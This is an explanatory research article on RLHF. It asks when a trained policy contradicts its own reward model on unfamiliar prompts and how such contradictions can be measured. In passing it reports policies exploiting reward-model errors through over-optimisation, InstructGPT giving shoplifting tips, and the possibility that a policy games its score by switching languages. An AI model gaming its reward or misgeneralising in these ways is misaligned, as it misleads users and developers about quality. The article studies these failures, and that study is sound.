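# Do policies trained with human feedback act against their own reward models in new situations?

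## What does it mean for a policy to act against its own reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. The *policy* is the model that writes the responses. The *reward model* reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Training makes the policy more likely to write responses that get high numbers. Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games. By 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues) described it as the central way of fine-tuning the leading language models.

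A policy learns from its reward model's scores, but on unfamiliar prompts it can still give responses that the reward model scores below the alternatives. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the reward model may be at fault for scoring that advice highly. But if the reward model correctly scores good advice higher and the policy gives the bad advice anyway, the policy is acting against its own reward model.

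### How the training works

InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3, is the usual reference point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to build it.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.

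Next came the reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, most of them written by the fine-tuned model. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, a better response and a worse one. The reward model is itself a language model, minus the layer that predicts words and with a single number $r(x,y)$ as output for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

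$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a contractor chooses A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the contractors' own answers. A score on its own therefore doesn't show whether the reward model favours or disfavours a response. To find out, one has to compare it with the score of another response to the same prompt.

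The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It receives a prompt from a separate set of 31,000, writes a response and gets a score, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

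Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It charges the policy for drifting away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price. Without such a penalty, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score well. (InstructGPT's full objective has a further term that preserves general language skills.)

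The penalty has a side effect that is easy to overlook. The policy that maximises this objective does not always pick the top-scoring response. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which means that the reference model's habits still count. Suppose the reference model writes A 99 times for every time it writes B, the reward model scores B higher by 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The ideal policy still writes A about 93% of the time. Some disagreement between policy and reward model is therefore there by design, even on training prompts and with perfect optimisation. How much depends on $\beta$. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it at 0.001, with a divergence that typically stayed below 100. Their penalty thus cost the policy less than 0.1 of a point,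 and they suspected that they could have done without it.

### The finished policy does not consult the reward model

When someone prompts a released chatbot, the policy computes probabilities for the next word, picks a word, and repeats. This calculation doesn't use the reward model's score, $r(x,y)$. The reward model shaped the policy during training, through many small changes to its weights, each made in response to a training prompt. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against assuming that a network trained this way must seek reward. Turner restricts the argument to the family of algorithms that includes PPO.

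Other designs do use the reward model when choosing what to do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent called PlaNet that generates many possible sequences of actions at every step, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results with a learned reward model before it acts. If PlaNet does something that its reward model scores badly, either its search or its predictions went wrong. Best-of-N sampling works partly the same way for a language model, since the system draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. An ordinary RLHF policy doesn't use its reward model when it responds, so it agrees with the reward model on a new prompt only if the training happened to generalise that way.

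In the standard statement of this problem, Casper and colleagues write that a policy can perform poorly in deployment "even if rewards seen during training were perfectly correct". They list this as a problem with the policy, separate from faults in the reward model. Prompts in deployment can always differ from those in training, and a policy can learn to pursue something that merely went together with the true goal. They class the problem as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it. However, their statement covers only the rewards given during training. They don't say what the reward model would output on a new prompt, where it might be right or badly wrong.

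### What can be new, and to which model

The reward model learns from comparison data, the policy trains on a set of reinforcement learning prompts, and after release the policy receives whatever users send. These three sets of inputs need not match.

InstructGPT's comparison prompts came from customers and contractors, but its reinforcement learning prompts came only from customers. So the reward model was trained on human judgements for some contractor-written prompts that the policy was never trained on during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had the opposite mismatch. They ran reinforcement learning on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data plus 369,000 written by a language model, and no human had compared responses to the latter. The phrase "off the training distribution" is therefore imprecise unless it specifies whether the training is the policy's or the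 reward model's.

It also matters whether the prompt or the response is new. A new prompt affects both models. A response can be new even when the prompt is ordinary, and this chiefly affects the reward model, which has to score it. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the prompt is a question about how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is fluent but wrong, giving the national total of electors as 270 instead of 538. Their reward model strongly favoured the wrong answer. Anthropic researchers had written that answer, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text produced by models. Bai and colleagues suggest that this difference caused the error.

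Users and the outside world supply new prompts, while reinforcement learning itself leads to new responses because its purpose is to change how the policy writes. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models are typically inaccurate on responses unlike their training data, and that the policy will learn to produce such responses. In long conversations, new responses also create new prompts, because the policy's earlier responses become part of its next prompt.

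### Four cases

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice used to meet friends in restaurants, so the assistant booked restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks it to set up a catch-up with Bob, and she would prefer a video call. The example has no reward model, but we can add one trained on Alice's choices from before the pandemic. Alice's current wishes are then the independent standard for judging both the assistant and the reward model.

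| | Policy follows the reward model | Policy contradicts the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model is right:** it scores the video call higher | The assistant sets up a video call. *Intended behaviour* | The assistant books a restaurant. *Goal misgeneralisation, or lack of ability* |
| **Reward model is wrong:** it scores the restaurant higher | The assistant books a restaurant. *Reward misspecification* | The assistant sets up a video call. *Good behaviour in spite of the reward model* |

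Reward misspecification means that the reward itself gives high scores to unwanted behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation means that the policy competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although the feedback in training was correct. Alice gets the same result in either case, a table for two that she did not want. To tell the two apart, somebody has to run the reward model on both options and see which scores higher, because watching the assistant more closely will not show the difference. The contradiction rate is the share of new inputs on which the reward model and the judge both rate an alternative above what the policy did.

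When the reward model is wrong, the policy can contradict it for reasons other than luck. The policy also learned from a vast amount of text before any feedback, and from example answers, and either could lead it to act correctly where the reward model fails. But if there are more than two options, the policy can contradict a wrong reward model and still be wrong itself, as when the assistant cancels on Bob altogether.

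When a policy and its reward model agree on a prompt that is new to both, the cause may be a habit that both learned from the same earlier data about restaurants. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the policy follows the reward model.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) sets out a similar scheme. In a new environment, a policy may behave incompetently, competently and well, competently and badly with high reward (misspecification), or competently and badly with low reward (goal misgeneralisation). Good behaviour counts as aligned whatever its reward, so the scheme has no separate category for a policy that behaves well by ignoring a wrong reward model. Ngo adds that such categories become unclear when the new environment is very different from the old one, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it, even for human evaluators. In that case,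 a learned reward model will still output a number, but there is no agreed verdict to check it against.

This difficulty arises in real systems. InstructGPT gave detailed tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues suggest this may be goal misgeneralisation, because training consisted mostly of innocent questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model that favoured the shoplifting tips might then be accurate by the training standard but wrong by the evaluation standard, so the same answer can belong in different cells of the table depending on the standard used. One InstructGPT author guessed that the rewards for such answers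 had been noisy, and Shah and colleagues do not settle whether this was goal misgeneralisation.

### A different goal or a lack of ability

A policy can also contradict a correct reward model because it lacks the ability to do better. Suppose the assistant tries to arrange the video call but sends Bob a broken link. The reward model would score a working link higher, so this is a contradiction, but it isn't caused by a rival goal.

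Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the difference into a formal test. They compare two kinds of explanation for a policy's behaviour $\tau$ in the new environment. "Agents" act so as to raise some reward function, whichever it may be. "Devices" simply run a fixed rule. The policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward and, on average, the agent explanation makes its behaviour more probable:

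$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In plainer terms, the behaviour looks purposeful and the purpose is the wrong one.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must also have been able to achieve the intended goal. Their provisional test of ability is whether a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, quickly produces the right behaviour. For example, if the assistant produces a working link once it is reminded that Alice prefers video calls, it already had the ability. The two definitions differ on an assistant that has never learned to set up a video call and keeps booking restaurants. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralisation, whereas Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues' definition seems more useful for language models because it comes with a test.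 Neither definition requires that the model contain an explicit goal or want anything.

The difference matters because extra competence helps in one case and can hurt in the other. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a planning agent like PlaNet. Predicting the results of its actions more accurately should make it less clumsy, but if the reward model inside its planner is biased, the same improvement makes it more effective at doing the wrong thing.

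### What a better reward model would repair

When a policy follows a reward model that is wrong, correcting the reward model helps only if the developer also runs reinforcement learning again, on prompts where the correction makes a difference. Rohin Shah's *Pop quiz* (2023) explains that if the feedback is wrong only on inputs that never came up in training, correcting it there does not change the trained system.

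A commenter on *Pop quiz* went further, arguing that it makes no sense to classify failures by the reward a model *would have received* on an unseen input, because that reward had no influence on the finished policy. Shah agreed that this was a good reason for scepticism. The commenter is right that we can't infer a failure's cause from the table. The restaurant booking came from old rewards and the way the network generalised, whatever the reward model would output today. But the hypothetical score is still useful for deciding what to do next.

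If the reward model already scores the video call higher, improving the reward model further is wasted effort. The policy needs training on a wider range of prompts, and the existing reward model can score its responses without new human labels, much as Bai and colleagues' reward model did with their 369,000 machine-written prompts. Developers could also use the reward model after release, through best-of-N sampling, if the policy produces the better response at least some of the time.

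## How can the disagreement be measured?

InstructGPT gave tips on stealing from a grocery store, which may or may not have been a case of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind proposed settling the question by asking whether the contractors would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the feedback favoured refusing and the policy generalised badly. If not, the feedback itself favoured the shoplifting tips. This is a thought experiment about what people would have said, but anyone who has the reward model can run it on both responses today, so such disagreements can be counted.

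### Counting contradictions

The procedure starts with a set of prompts unlike those in the policy's training. For each prompt $x$, the experimenter samples one response $y$ from the policy and fixes an alternative $a$, such as a polite refusal. The reward model scores both. An independent judge (a person, a stronger model or an exact checker) also compares them, without knowing which one the policy wrote. To "reject" a response here just means to put the alternative above it. Over $n$ prompts, the contradiction rate is the share of responses that both of them reject:

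$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, r(x_i,a_i) > r(x_i,y_i) \;\text{ and the judge prefers } a_i \text{ to } y_i \right]$$

A second useful number is the share of the policy's failures that the reward model also rejects, which is $C$ divided by the share of prompts on which the judge rejects the response.

In an invented example, a policy responds to 1,000 prompts. The judge rejects 200 of the responses, and the reward model rejects 120 of those 200, so the contradiction rate is 12%. On the other 80, or 8% of all prompts, the policy and the reward model make the same mistake. The reward model also rejects 70 responses that the judge accepts.

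| | Reward model favours the policy's response | Reward model favours the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge favours the policy's response** | 730 | 70 |
| **Judge favours the alternative** | 80 (shared errors) | 120 (contradictions) |

The reward model agrees with the judge on 850 of the 1,000 pairs, so its accuracy is 85%, but it is right on only 60% of the policy's 200 failures. If all 150 of its errors fell on those failures, there would be 50 contradictions, and if none did, there would be 200. Given only the published accuracy and the number of failures, the contradiction rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

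Sampling error is tolerable at this sample size, about 2 percentage points either way on the 12% and 7 points on the 60%. The judge's errors are a bigger worry. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard and the contractors erred independently, each would depart from the majority view about 16% of the time. If the table above represents the majority view and a single contractor judges the same responses, the count of contradictions falls only from 120 to about 112, because a false contradiction requires the contractor and the reward model to err on the same response. But the contractor also wrongly fails 128 of the 800 acceptable responses. This lowers the share of failures that the reward model rejects from 60% to 38%, making the reward model look far worse than it is. Taking the majority of three contractors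 would reduce the 16% error rate to about 7%.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure in *It Takes Two*. They fine-tuned versions of the language model LLaMA2-7B to answer questions from Stack Exchange, and took responses to 1,000 prompts from two policies of different quality. Annotators picked the better response in each pair without knowing which policy had written which. The team's best reward model disagreed with the annotators on 35% to 40% of pairs (the paper gives both figures), although it had done well on responses from existing datasets. This rate corresponds to the total of the two cells in the table where judge and reward model differ, 80 and 70, not to the cell with the 120. Some of the disagreement must also be noise from the annotators. The two policies had not yet trained against the reward model, so they couldn't have contradicted it in the sense that matters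 here.

### Scores from different prompts don't compare

It would be simpler to do without alternatives and count the responses that get low scores. This fails because only score differences within a prompt matter to the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model can therefore add a different amount $C(x)$ to its scores for each prompt $x$ without changing a single prediction:

$$\big(r(x,A) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + C(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

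Training does not determine these per-prompt constants. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constants also do not affect which policy maximises the KL-penalised objective. So if a response to a theft question scores −1 and a response to a recipe question scores 2, the gap may come entirely from the two prompts' constants. Ouyang and colleagues' zero point doesn't help, since it still leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined. For the same reason, a fall in a policy's average score when it moves to unfamiliar prompts is not evidence that it has got worse.

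Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they wanted to combine several reward models. They added a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. A score of zero then means roughly "as good as the responses that people compared for this prompt", but nothing enforces this for prompts without comparisons. They also point out that the problem doesn't arise for reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Counting low scores is valid for that kind of model.

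### What to compare the response with

The choice of alternative can reverse the result. Given the same grocery store prompt, GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was made from, wrote a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder. A contractor told to put helpfulness first would probably prefer InstructGPT's tips to that list, and so would a reward model trained on such choices, so the tips would not contradict the reward model. If the alternative were a polite refusal, the contractor and the reward model might both prefer the refusal, and the same tips would then contradict the same reward model.

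A refusal is a poor alternative for ordinary prompts because it nearly always loses, so the contradiction rate is close to zero. An expert's answer beats most of what the policy writes, so the rate mainly measures how much less able the policy is than the expert. The reward model may also misjudge expert prose if it has never seen any, as in the example about presidential elections.

Comparing a policy's response with a second sample from the same policy makes the contradiction rate meaningless. The two samples are interchangeable, so when the judge and the reward model agree on which is better, they favour the second one half of the time. If they agree on 70% of pairs, the contradiction rate is 35%, whatever the policy has learned.

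The best alternative is probably a response the policy could have written that shows the intended behaviour, like the refusal for the theft question or the video call for Alice. The experimenter has to choose it before seeing any scores, because among enough candidates there will almost always be one that both the judge and the reward model rank above what the policy wrote.

### How much a perfectly trained policy would contradict

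Because of the KL penalty, even a perfectly trained policy contradicts its reward model some of the time. How often follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which Rafailov and colleagues derive from the training objective. For a single prompt, that objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$:

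$$\min_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. It doesn't, so call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. Solving the same equation for $r$ gives the implicit reward, which is the reward that a policy appears to follow. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as the prior belief about what to write and the reward as the evidence that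 updates it.

For example, a prompt might have two possible responses. The reference model writes the worse one with probability 0.9 and the better one with probability 0.1. The reward model scores the better one higher by 2, which means it predicts that 88% of people would choose the better response. With $\beta = 1$, the worse response has weight 0.9 and the better one has weight $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.74$, so the perfectly trained policy gives the worse response with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.74)$, or about 55%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better response's weight rises to $0.1 \times e^{4} \approx 5.5$, and the probability of the worse response falls to about 14%.

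Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out where the balance tips. The optimal policy favours the better response only if

$$\frac{r(x,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,y_{\text{worse}})}{\beta} > \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, so a gap of 2 is slightly too small at $\beta = 1$. The paper stresses that this is not a failure of RLHF, which has struck exactly the balance that its objective specifies.

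The penalty alone could thus produce a contradiction rate of 12%. One could test this by drawing many responses from the reference model, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and calculating the share of the total weight on responses that both the judge and the reward model reject. This needs no further training, but the judge has to evaluate more responses. The estimate also becomes unreliable when $\beta$ is small, because one or two responses then carry nearly all the weight.

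Bai and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.001. At that value, a reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds by $e^{2000}$, so the optimal policy would practically never write the worse of two responses. No real training run gets near that optimum, so the formula gives a baseline of zero that no actual policy could meet. A practical baseline is the policy's contradiction rate on its own training prompts, measured with the same judge and the same kind of alternative. If the rate is 9% on those prompts and 12% on new ones, the change of inputs can explain at most 3 percentage points, and some of that increase may be due to the new prompts being harder.

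In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses that people had already compared and counted how often a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Llama 2 7B Chat did so for 40% of pairs, while they calculated that a perfectly trained policy would do so for 91% to 100%, depending on $\beta$. After correcting for response length, the figures were 53% for the model and 87% to 100% for the ideal policy.

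On these figures, the penalty accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. But the 40% comes from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed texts, many of which it might never produce, so it doesn't measure what the model writes. Longer texts get lower probabilities simply because they are longer, and people tend to prefer longer responses, which may be why the result is worse than a coin toss. Chen and colleagues also found that this accuracy rises with people's preference for the model's actual responses only while the model stays close to its reference model. Further away, the two move in opposite directions. The accuracy is also based on the raters' verdicts, not those of each model's own reward model. Sampling responses is therefore a safer way to count contradictions.

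### Letting the reward model pick from N responses

The experimenter can also get the alternatives from the policy itself, by drawing N samples for each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scores highest (best-of-N sampling). The judge then compares this pick with an ordinary sample. If the pick usually wins, the reward model's scores still track quality on these prompts, and the policy's ordinary samples don't fully reflect that. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-N in a similar way to test reward models, with N as high as 2,048. An advantage mentioned in the paper is that only the order of the scores matters, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't affect the result.

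The gap between the pick and the ordinary sample is hard to interpret because even a perfectly trained policy has one. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the policy writes the worse response 55% of the time. The best of four samples is the worse response only when all four are, which happens 9% of the time. The gap is therefore 46 points, even with a flawless reward model and prompts that are not new.

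*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can produce a worse policy in reinforcement learning than a less accurate reward model does. A large gap may therefore mean that the policy had trouble learning from its reward model.

Best-of-N can also miss contradictions, and it is most likely to miss the worst ones. If the policy writes the good response 1% of the time, 16 samples will include it on only about 15% of prompts. If an assistant always books restaurants, all 16 samples will be restaurant bookings, so the reward model has no better response to select and the gap is close to zero. A policy that contradicts its reward model on every prompt then appears to agree with it perfectly. This is a realistic worry because reinforcement learning typically narrows the range of what a model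 writes, as Bai and colleagues note. Drawing the N responses from the reference model instead avoids some of this problem. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) makes that comparison for image-generation models.

When the reward model picks the best of N responses, someone other than the reward model has to judge that response, because the reward model always scores it at least as high as the others. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger N also makes it easier to find responses that score well only because the reward model is mistaken.

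### Scoring with a second reward model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a second reward model instead. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) split the prompts in their preference data into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They used one model to train their policies and the other to score the policies' responses to 1,000 prompts held out from all training. The policies' average scores can be compared because every policy answers the same prompts, so any constant added to all scores for a given prompt cancels out.

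If the first reward model scores the policy's response above the alternative and the second does the reverse, the policy has probably exploited a quirk of the first. If both score the alternative higher, the policy seems to have contradicted its own reward model. Bai and colleagues ran the same kind of check on the policies they trained. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower than the first's. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy was over-optimising against the first model.

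The method's weakness is that both models may make the same mistakes. Mukobi and colleagues found that their two models tended to give the same response similar scores, which would happen whether both were right or both had the same faults. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. When one reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretraining run scored that response higher than reward models from other runs did. So two reward models built on the same pretrained model, as in most such checks, will miss some of each other's errors, even if they are trained on different comparisons. Separate pretraining reduced the problem, but some errors appeared in all the models.

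*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) measures robustness by the difference between two reward models' scores on responses chosen by best-of-N sampling. How much this difference grows with N matters more than its size, because a constant difference may only reflect the models' arbitrary zero points.

Pretraining the reward models separately does not help if the people who supplied the comparisons had the wrong instructions. Suppose OpenAI had split its contractors' rankings in two and trained a reward model on each half. Both halves would come from people who put helpfulness first. If those people liked the shoplifting tips, both models would score the tips above a refusal, and the answer would count as a success for the policy rather than as a shared error. To catch it, the judge has to apply the standard that the developer actually cares about, which in practice means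 asking people again. That need not be prohibitively expensive. Lu and colleagues had people compare responses to 1,000 prompts, as many as in the worked example above.

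## Do reward models stay accurate on inputs unlike their training data?

A policy's mistake counts as a contradiction only when the reward model ranks the two responses correctly. Reward models still get some unfamiliar inputs right, so contradictions are possible. How accurate reward models remain depends heavily on how the inputs differ from the training data. New prompts seem to reduce accuracy less than new kinds of response do, and reward models have particular trouble with the responses that policies write.

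### Changing the prompt or the response

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They had an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project judge summaries. Each prompt was a text, and each pair of responses was two summaries of it, one of which people had already picked as better. To make the inputs unfamiliar, they machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

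| Text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's confidence and how often it was right. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, over three times as much as translating the texts did.

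Reward models may tolerate new prompts partly because they rely little on the prompt. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the prompt was entirely random words. A reward model that can rank two summaries without a readable source text is probably judging the summaries on their own, for instance by their fluency. This works only if the better response would be better in any context.

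Randomly changing words in the summaries had a different effect. With light noise, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the reward model was most overconfident on responses that looked almost normal. With heavy noise, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. LeVine and colleagues warn that random word changes don't represent any real-world shift, and that with heavy noise the original human verdicts may no longer hold.

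They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, assuming that familiar pairs get higher scores. Given one pair of translated summaries and one English pair, the method identified the translated one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For translated prompts, the figure was 63%. This poor performance isn't surprising, since training determines only the differences between scores, not their overall level.

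These results all come from one reward model that is now several years old. The translation software may also have blurred some of the differences between good and bad summaries, which would make the drop in accuracy from new responses look larger than it was.

### Harder prompts and rewordings

Newer reward models do much better on many kinds of prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. On most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random scores would succeed 25% of the time. Of more than 100 reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, averaging 84.1%.

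The scores behind that average vary widely. The Skywork model got 98.4% when the bad responses were off-topic and 96.7% on whether to comply with or refuse potentially harmful requests. It got 84.6% on factual errors, 77.6% on mathematics, and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". These scores look worse than they would if each bad response were compared with the good one separately, because the model fails if even one of three bad responses beats the good one. A score of 66.3% is compatible with getting anywhere from 66% to 89% of the individual pairs right. The 96.7% for potentially harmful requests may overstate the model's accuracy, because Malik and colleagues avoided requests on which users might reasonably disagree.

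Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because picking one response out of four is harder than picking one out of two. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' models than for models Malik's team had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

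Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found more direct evidence of this kind of overfitting. They altered RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or stray quotation marks, and inserting useless comments in code. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution gave its final answer in a box and every wrong one gave it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so the reward model's scores had depended partly on format. Some of the other changes lowered accuracy to well below 50%.

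For a reward model that they trained themselves by the usual method, the results were as follows:

| Type of prompt | Original accuracy | After all changes | Points lost to paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Of these changes, paraphrasing is the closest to what ordinary users do, and it lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points. Many of the others are adversarial. Most alter both the prompt and the responses, so the table can't show which matters more. Training the reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase roughly halved the drop in accuracy on chat, from 15.3 points to 7.9, but lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 3 points.

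More recent models have the same weakness. *Reward Auditor* (2025) applied ten perturbations to chat data and reports that every one had a statistically significant effect on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the winner on RewardBench 2. Statistical significance does not measure how large these effects are.

### Other languages and other standards

*mR3* (2025) describes existing reward models as still worse in other languages than in English. The gap may be closing, since *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beat the original baselines on M-RewardBench, a version of RewardBench in more than 20 other languages.

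*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports accuracies of 71% in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. These are for an implicit reward, calculated from a language model's probabilities, so they are only a rough guide to separately trained reward models. Still, accuracy was 2 to 10 points lower than in English, which is consistent with what LeVine and colleagues found.

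*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines how evaluators' scores for the same content shift between languages. If a reward model raises all scores in one language by the same amount, its rankings within that language stay the same. But a policy could raise its score by switching to that language, whether or not the user can read it.

Sometimes accuracy falls because the test data were labelled by a different standard. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models trained on a weaker model's judgements did worse on other preference datasets. One of those datasets ranks responses by safety, and another uses several criteria for responsible AI. The datasets also differ in prompt and response length, and the paper concludes that none of these differences can be singled out as the cause. A reward model that fails on such a dataset may still be applying the standard it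 learned, as InstructGPT's might have done if it favoured the shoplifting tips.

A reward model can also generalise widely but learn the wrong preference. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on comparisons with the labels reversed, so that the harmful response counted as the better one. The preference for harm carried over to general questions unlike anything in the training data. None of the language models fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs came close to the reward model's result. If bad labels affect reward models more than policies, some policies will behave well even when their reward model favours bad responses.

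### The policy's own responses

Benchmark responses come from many models and some human writers. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses from a single policy, and it can be much less accurate on these. *It Takes Two* had people compare two policies' answers as part of an attempt to find out why better reward models had stopped producing better policies.

Lu and colleagues trained ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality from LLaMA2-7B, using up to 10,000 example answers and 100,000 comparisons from Stack Exchange. They then ran PPO on each pairing. Beyond a certain point, a better policy or reward model no longer improved the result.

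The reward model's disagreement with human annotators appeared only when it ranked answers that the policies themselves had written. It disagreed on 35% of these pairs according to the paper's abstract and about 40% according to its body, while random choice would give 50%. Agreement was similar across LLaMA2 model sizes, at 60.5% for 7B, 60.7% for 13B and 60.4% for 70B. New prompts made little difference. On the reinforcement learning prompts, the policy kept 96% of the quality it had on the prompts from its own fine-tuning stage, and the reward model could tell good dataset answers from bad ones about equally well on all three sets of prompts.

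Annotator error explains some of the low measured accuracy. If the annotators erred as often as InstructGPT's contractors, about 16% of the time, the reward model's true accuracy was between 65% and 72%, which is higher than the raw figures but still poor.

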